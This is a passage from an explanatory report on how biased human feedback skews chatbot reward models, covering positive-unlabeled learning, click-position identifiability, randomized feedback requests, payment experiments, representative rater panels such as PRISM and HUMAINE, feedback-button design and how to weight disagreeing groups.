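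Wang and colleagues found that performance dropped when they froze the propensity network, and they take this as evidence that propensities vary between answers. But in their simulation all liked answers have the same propensity, so the frozen network probably did badly because its propensities were fixed at the wrong level.

### What would separate preference from propensity

Researchers have studied this problem for longer as positive-unlabeled learning, where some positive cases are labeled and everything else is unknown. Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2023), in *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data*, give the example of a migraine-reporting app. If a patient reports nothing on a given day, they may have had no migraine or may not have bothered to report one. The paper says that separating the probability of a migraine from the probability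 of reporting it is "clearly impossible in general". Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, point out that a model fits such data perfectly if it sets every propensity, the probability that a positive case is labeled, to 1.

Bekker and Davis suggest looking for cases that are certainly positive. For example, any web page with a "buy" button must be commercial, so the share of those pages labeled as commercial gives the propensity. A chatbot company might treat code that passes all of a user's tests as certainly liked. If users copy such code 50% of the time on laptops and 20% on phones, those are the two propensities. Other code that laptop users copy 30% of the time would then have a 60% chance of being liked. This works only if propensity depends on the device and not on the kind of answer, so it wouldn't give the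 propensity for copying a friendly chat.

A second approach restricts the form of the two probabilities. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, show that the parameters can be recovered if both probabilities are logistic functions of the observed traits. Rejchel and colleagues add that this does not determine which function is which, so they assume that the traits have a stronger total effect on the true class than on the propensity. There is no obvious reason for that to hold for chatbots, where the type of conversation could easily affect copying more than liking. The recovery result also doesn't apply to ImplicitRM's networks, because their hidden layers make them more flexible than logistic functions.

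Search engines offer a third approach. A user clicks on a result only after noticing it and finding it relevant, so the click rate is again a product of two probabilities. But noticing depends mostly on a result's position on the page, and the same result can appear in different positions. *Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves exactly when this variation is enough to recover relevance from clicks. The test uses a graph with a point for each position and a line between two points if some result has appeared in both positions. The click rates determine the relevance of all results, up to a common scale, if and only if every point is connected to every other, directly or through a chain.

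The same reasoning could work for a chatbot if propensity depended only on the setting and preference only on the answer. Suppose users copy one answer 40% of the time on laptops and 20% on phones. Propensity on phones must then be half what it is on laptops. If a second answer appears only on phones and users copy it 30% of the time, they would copy it 60% of the time on laptops, so people like it 1.5 times as often as the first. ImplicitRM can't make this comparison, because both of its networks take only the text as input, and no separate setting varies while the answer stays the same.

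*Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (2022) shows how easily such links can be missing. In its example, the analyst knows every click rate in two rankings of the same four results. Two of the results trade places at the top, which lets the analyst work out their relevance. The other two never appear in the top positions, so many different relevance values fit their click rates equally well. Showing either of them once in a top position would solve the problem. Chen and colleagues show how to find the smallest set of swaps that connects all the positions. They also offer an easier fix that treats two positions as equally noticeable, though this may introduce errors. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* similarly recommends targeted interventions for reward models, because observational data has limits.

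A chatbot writes most of its answers once, for one user, so a company would have to deliberately show the same answer in several settings or group similar answers together. Even then, the company would learn only relative preferences, which are enough to rank answers but not to estimate what share of users are satisfied.

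## Collecting feedback so that less correction is needed

A company can avoid some of these problems by choosing which users to ask about which answers, instead of waiting for users to react. The chance that a user's feedback enters the data is the chance that the company asks for it multiplied by the chance that the user responds. If the company asks at random, it knows the first chance exactly, so only the second can skew the data.

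### Asking at random

Suppose a chatbot asks users to rate one in every thousand answers, chosen at random. The ratings then depend much less on who finds the feedback button or likes to praise the last message of a chat. But people can still ignore the request. If 30% respond and 60% of those are satisfied, the company knows that 18% of the people it asked are satisfied and 12% are not. The other 70% could all be satisfied, or none of them could be, so the true share lies between 18% and 88%. If 90% respond and the same share of them are satisfied, the range is 54% to 64%. Once a company has asked a few thousand people, it will usually learn more by getting more of them to answer than by asking thousands of others.

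Varying the payment at random gives some idea of what the silent people think. Suppose a company offers half of the people it asks $1 and the other half $5, with these invented results:

| Offer | Share who respond | Satisfied share of respondents | Satisfied respondents per 100 people asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 20% | 50% | 10 |
| $5 | 60% | 65% | 39 |

If everyone who answers for $1 would also answer for $5, the larger offer brings in 40 more people per hundred. About 73% of them (29 people) are satisfied, so people who need more persuading are happier with the chatbot. If those who refuse even $5 resemble the people the larger offer brought in, overall satisfaction is 68%. Heckman's model uses the same kind of comparison, and payment here serves the same purpose as the size of the rating button in the earlier example.

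Well-paid people may also give kinder ratings. To check, the company could offer everyone $1, then surprise a random half of those who accept with another $4 before they rate anything. Both halves accepted the same offer, so any difference in their ratings must come from the extra money.

Raising the payment for one group can fill a quota, but it reveals much less about reluctant participants than varying payment at random. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans to judge AI answers to political questions, aiming for 45% conservatives, 15% moderates and 40% liberals. Liberals and moderates filled their places within a few days at $2.25 each, so the researchers reopened the survey to conservatives alone at $3.00. Because the conservatives who joined for the higher payment also joined later, comparing them with the earlier ones couldn't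 separate the effect of reluctance from the effect of timing. Offering both amounts at random from the start would have shown whether reluctant conservatives judge AI answers differently.

### Random items as a yardstick

Researchers who study recommender systems have long randomised the items that people rate. Schnabel and colleagues tested propensity weighting on two datasets, one of Yahoo songs and one of coats, and both include ratings of randomly chosen items. When Yahoo's listeners chose which songs to rate, their ratings were concentrated on a few songs. *Candidate Set Sampling for Evaluating Top-N Recommendation* (2023) reports a Gini index of 0.56 for those ratings, where 0 means that every song has the same number of ratings. The index for the ratings of randomly chosen songs is 0.08.

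Such data can also help train and tune a system, as well as test it. *Bounding System-Induced Biases in Recommender Systems with A Randomized Dataset* (2023) uses a tenth of Yahoo's random ratings for training, another tenth for tuning, and the rest for testing. The main drawback is noise. *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (2023) warns that ratings of 10 songs or 16 coats per person may not capture someone's tastes. KuaiRec, a newer dataset from a video app, avoids this by recording 1,411 users' reactions to nearly all of 3,327 items. Few companies seem to publish similar data, since *Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (2026) still relies on these three datasets, and the Yahoo one dates from 2009.

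A chatbot company could build an equivalent by paying users to rate a random selection of the answers they had received. Strangers could rate the answers too, but they often couldn't tell whether an answer had solved the user's problem. The company could then use the users' ratings to calibrate its votes, which are much more numerous. In the earlier example with 30 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down, the satisfied share depended on κ, the dissatisfied users' voting rate divided by the satisfied users'. If 60% of the random ratings are positive, the estimate of κ is (0.6/0.4)/(30/60) = 3. With 400 random ratings, sampling error leaves κ between about 2.5 and 3.7, whereas the votes alone were compatible with anything from 1 to 8 and beyond. The company would have to repeat this from time to time, because a new version of the chatbot could change κ.

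### Recruiting a deliberate mix

Random requests for feedback reproduce the mix of people who already use a product. To hear from others, or from enough members of a small group, a developer has to recruit them. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes feedback from participants recruited this way in late 2023, who were born in 75 countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a larger dataset from Meta. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a set of evaluations by the recruitment platform Prolific.

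| Collection | Raters | Groups balanced | Material judged | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (Kirk and colleagues) | 1,500 | World regions, and gender where possible; age, gender and ethnicity in Britain and the US | 8,011 conversations with 21 models | £9 an hour |
| Community Alignment (Zhang and colleagues) | 3,603 | Age, gender and ethnicity in five countries, for a subset of 2,215 raters | 233,319 comparisons | $28–90 an hour |
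| HUMAINE (Petrova and colleagues) | 23,404 | Age, ethnicity and politics in Britain and the US | Conversations with 28 models | £9 an hour |
| Political answers (Stray and colleagues) | 7,434 | Politics in the US | 1,600 answers on 20 issues | $2.25 or $3.00 for about 10 minutes |

Quotas didn't remove every skew. PRISM's participants were still disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all of them spoke English. Three of the four projects recruited through Prolific, so they depend on people who sign up for paid online studies, whatever their age or politics.

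In PRISM, the ranking of models depended on who rated them. A small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and a small Llama model ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. Some of this variation is probably chance, because random samples of 100 people also disagreed a good deal about the top ten. OpenAI's models did significantly worse in PRISM than when Kirk and colleagues applied the same ranking method to Chatbot Arena votes. This difference may be due more to the prompts than to the people, because PRISM asked for conversations about values and controversies, while Arena users bring more coding and practical tasks.

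HUMAINE compares groups of raters within a single study. Each participant sent the same messages to two unnamed chatbots and then picked a winner. A statistical model estimated an overall score for each chatbot plus an adjustment for each group, and weighted the results to match the census. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic ones. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly first overall, so the mix of raters mattered less at the top. Participants chose their own topics, so part of the age gap may reflect what people of different ages ask about. Prolific, which produced HUMAINE, sells access to participants and benefits if developers conclude that the choice of raters matters,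 though it has released the data.

Stray and colleagues had better control over the material, because they assigned fixed questions and answers at random. Participants stated their own position on each issue, then rated an answer without knowing which model had written it. Average approval, on a scale from 0 to 1, was as follows:

| Answer | Raters on the conservative side | Raters on the liberal side |
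|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4, instructed to present both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |

By these figures, Claude's default answers score higher than GPT's when the raters are evenly split, but GPT's score higher if more than about two thirds of the raters are on the liberal side. The answers that present both sides beat both defaults until the liberal share reaches about 73%. A skewed pool can therefore change which of two closely scored answers ranks higher, but it takes a larger skew to do so when both sides like one of the answers.

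These three studies compare finished models, so they can't show that a chatbot trained on a different mix of raters would behave differently. Ali and colleagues' experiment, which trained the same models on different groups' ratings, is better evidence for that.

### Diverse raters need diverse answers

Even a perfectly mixed group of raters can choose only among the answers they are shown. If a grieving rater wants an answer that draws on their faith, but all four candidates are secular, their choice can't reflect that wish.

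Zhang and colleagues found that this problem is common. They used the polling company YouGov to recruit nationally representative samples, 15,000 people in all, from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers that expressed different values, and their preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 models answered the same 60 prompts in English, nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model generated four answers independently, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer that expressed traditional values.

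To fix this, the researchers asked a model for four answers at once and told it that the answers should represent diverse values. That raised the 15% to 60%. To test what models learn from each kind of set, they had an AI judge pick the answer to each of PRISM's prompts that best expressed a given value, then trained Llama models on its choices. With independently generated answers, even from 21 different models, the trained versions expressed the value better than the originals only about half the time, which is roughly chance. With deliberately varied answers, they did so about 70% to 90% of the time.

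So changing the answers on offer clearly changed the trained behaviour. The experiment doesn't show what a real mix of raters would teach a chatbot, because an AI judge both made the choices and marked the results. The Community Alignment dataset combines varied answers with human raters. For 2,582 of its prompts, at least ten people judged the answers, so researchers can study disagreement directly.

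### Widening the pool or reducing bias within it

The projects that recruited through quotas rejected few people afterwards. HUMAINE removed fewer than 1.6% of its participants, for low effort, and Stray and colleagues removed 51 people, mainly for problems such as missing, copied or irrelevant comments. InstructGPT's screening required raters to agree with the researchers. Neither of these projects used such a test, which could have undone part of what the quotas achieved.

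In the Facebook decomposition, raising exposure helps more when friending bias is low. Similarly, recruiting raters more widely helps more when screening is fairer. At the invented company where over-fifties had a representation of 0.3, the gains from making each change alone add up to about 0.55, but making both would raise representation by 0.7.

It often makes sense to fix the screening bias first. Until the company does, it needs nearly 1.8 times as many applicants to get a given number of ratings from over-fifties as it would with unbiased screening. Rewriting an answer key is probably also cheaper than a recruitment campaign. The exception is a group with almost no applicants, because even a fairer test would admit very few of its members.

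A representative panel is fairly inexpensive if it is used only for measurement. PRISM's sessions took about 70 minutes on average, so pay for all 1,500 participants came to roughly £16,000. Surveying a random sample of 400 users at $3 each would cost $1,200 and, if nearly all of them answered, would estimate the share of satisfied users to within about 5 percentage points. In the earlier example, where satisfied users reacted 1.5 times as often as dissatisfied ones, the estimate from a million free reactions was off by 10 points. Training data costs much more, because a reward model needs many thousands of comparisons and Meta paid some annotators up to $90 an hour.

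### Designing the feedback buttons

Most users will never join a panel, so the design of ordinary feedback buttons still matters. Frik and colleagues found no feedback tool in 8 of the 40 AI products they inspected. Developers of the others almost always asked users for details of what had gone wrong, but asked less often, or in less depth, about what had gone right. Some asked about both on their websites but, in their phone apps, asked only what had gone wrong. A company that combined website and app feedback could easily mistake this difference in forms for lower satisfaction among phone users.

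The researchers also tested a prototype with 13 eBay users. All of them noticed thumbs placed below an AI answer, but some overlooked thumbs on top of a generated image. A text label made the buttons easier to spot. Most alternatives, such as a five-star scale, were less popular. When the imagined problem was serious, such as harmful content, some participants ignored the thumbs and looked for a way to report it. The most serious complaints may therefore be missing from the data developers use for training.

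These tests covered whether people could find and understand the tool, not how many would use it or how typical those people would be. A company could learn both by assigning designs to users at random and comparing how many people vote under each design and who they are.

### When two reward models disagree

A second source of data can reveal a problem that is hidden in the first. Nie and colleagues tracked two reward models for Meta's chatbot characters, one trained on conversations with ordinary users and the other on internal conversations. For version 12, the failed release described earlier, the first model gave the unusually high score, while the second scored the new answers above the old ones only 43.7% of the time, which suggested that the new version was worse. The researchers concluded that training had overfitted to the first model. Afterwards they treated a large gap between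 the two models' results as a warning sign, kept win rates below 65% and aimed for about 60%. The next three versions stayed within these limits, and engagement recovered.

The exact limits are based on one clear failure in eight public releases, so other developers shouldn't rely on them. Agreement between the two models would also have been weak reassurance, because both kinds of conversation went through the same annotation process and the models could share any skew in who the annotators were. The comparison would be more informative if the people giving feedback were selected differently for each model, for example if one model learned from a quota sample and the other from users' own votes.

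### Whose preferences should count

A representative sample shows what a population prefers, but a developer still has to decide what to do when people disagree. Kirk and colleagues simulated this decision by drawing groups from PRISM's American participants, letting each group choose the model it rated highest on average, and calculating how well that model suited others. Groups of 100 men chose worse for the population as a whole than representative groups of 100 did. Groups of 100 white people chose slightly better for the whole population than representative groups did, but worse for people who weren't white. The most popular model was the first choice of only 45% of people who saw it alongside three others.

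How a developer weights votes also affects how much influence each group has. In the HUMAINE votes that *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reanalyses, one ethnic group has 14,266 votes and another has 1,392. Counting every vote equally gives the larger group about ten times the influence of the smaller one. The developer can give the two groups equal influence instead, but then each vote from the smaller group counts about ten times as much as a vote from the larger.

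Stray and colleagues choose equality between groups. They define a neutral answer as one that can't gain approval on one side without losing it on the other, and that both sides approve of as equally as possible. They acknowledge the objection that treating unequal sides equally can preserve existing injustice. They reply that their rule favours the smaller side, which is often the less powerful one. This doesn't help where the less powerful side is larger. They also reply that openly favouring one side would drive the other to different sources, and that people disagree about which side has more power.

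Someone also has to decide which views count as a side. Stray and colleagues suggest a rule that guarantees a place to any cohesive group that makes up at least 1/k of the population, where k is the number of sides. A cohesive group making up 30% of the population would be guaranteed a place if there were four sides, but not if there were two.

Some preferences may be bad for the people who hold them. Kirk and colleagues mention participants who want humanlike chatbots despite evidence of harm. Better sampling would measure that preference more accurately, but it wouldn't show whether a developer should satisfy it.
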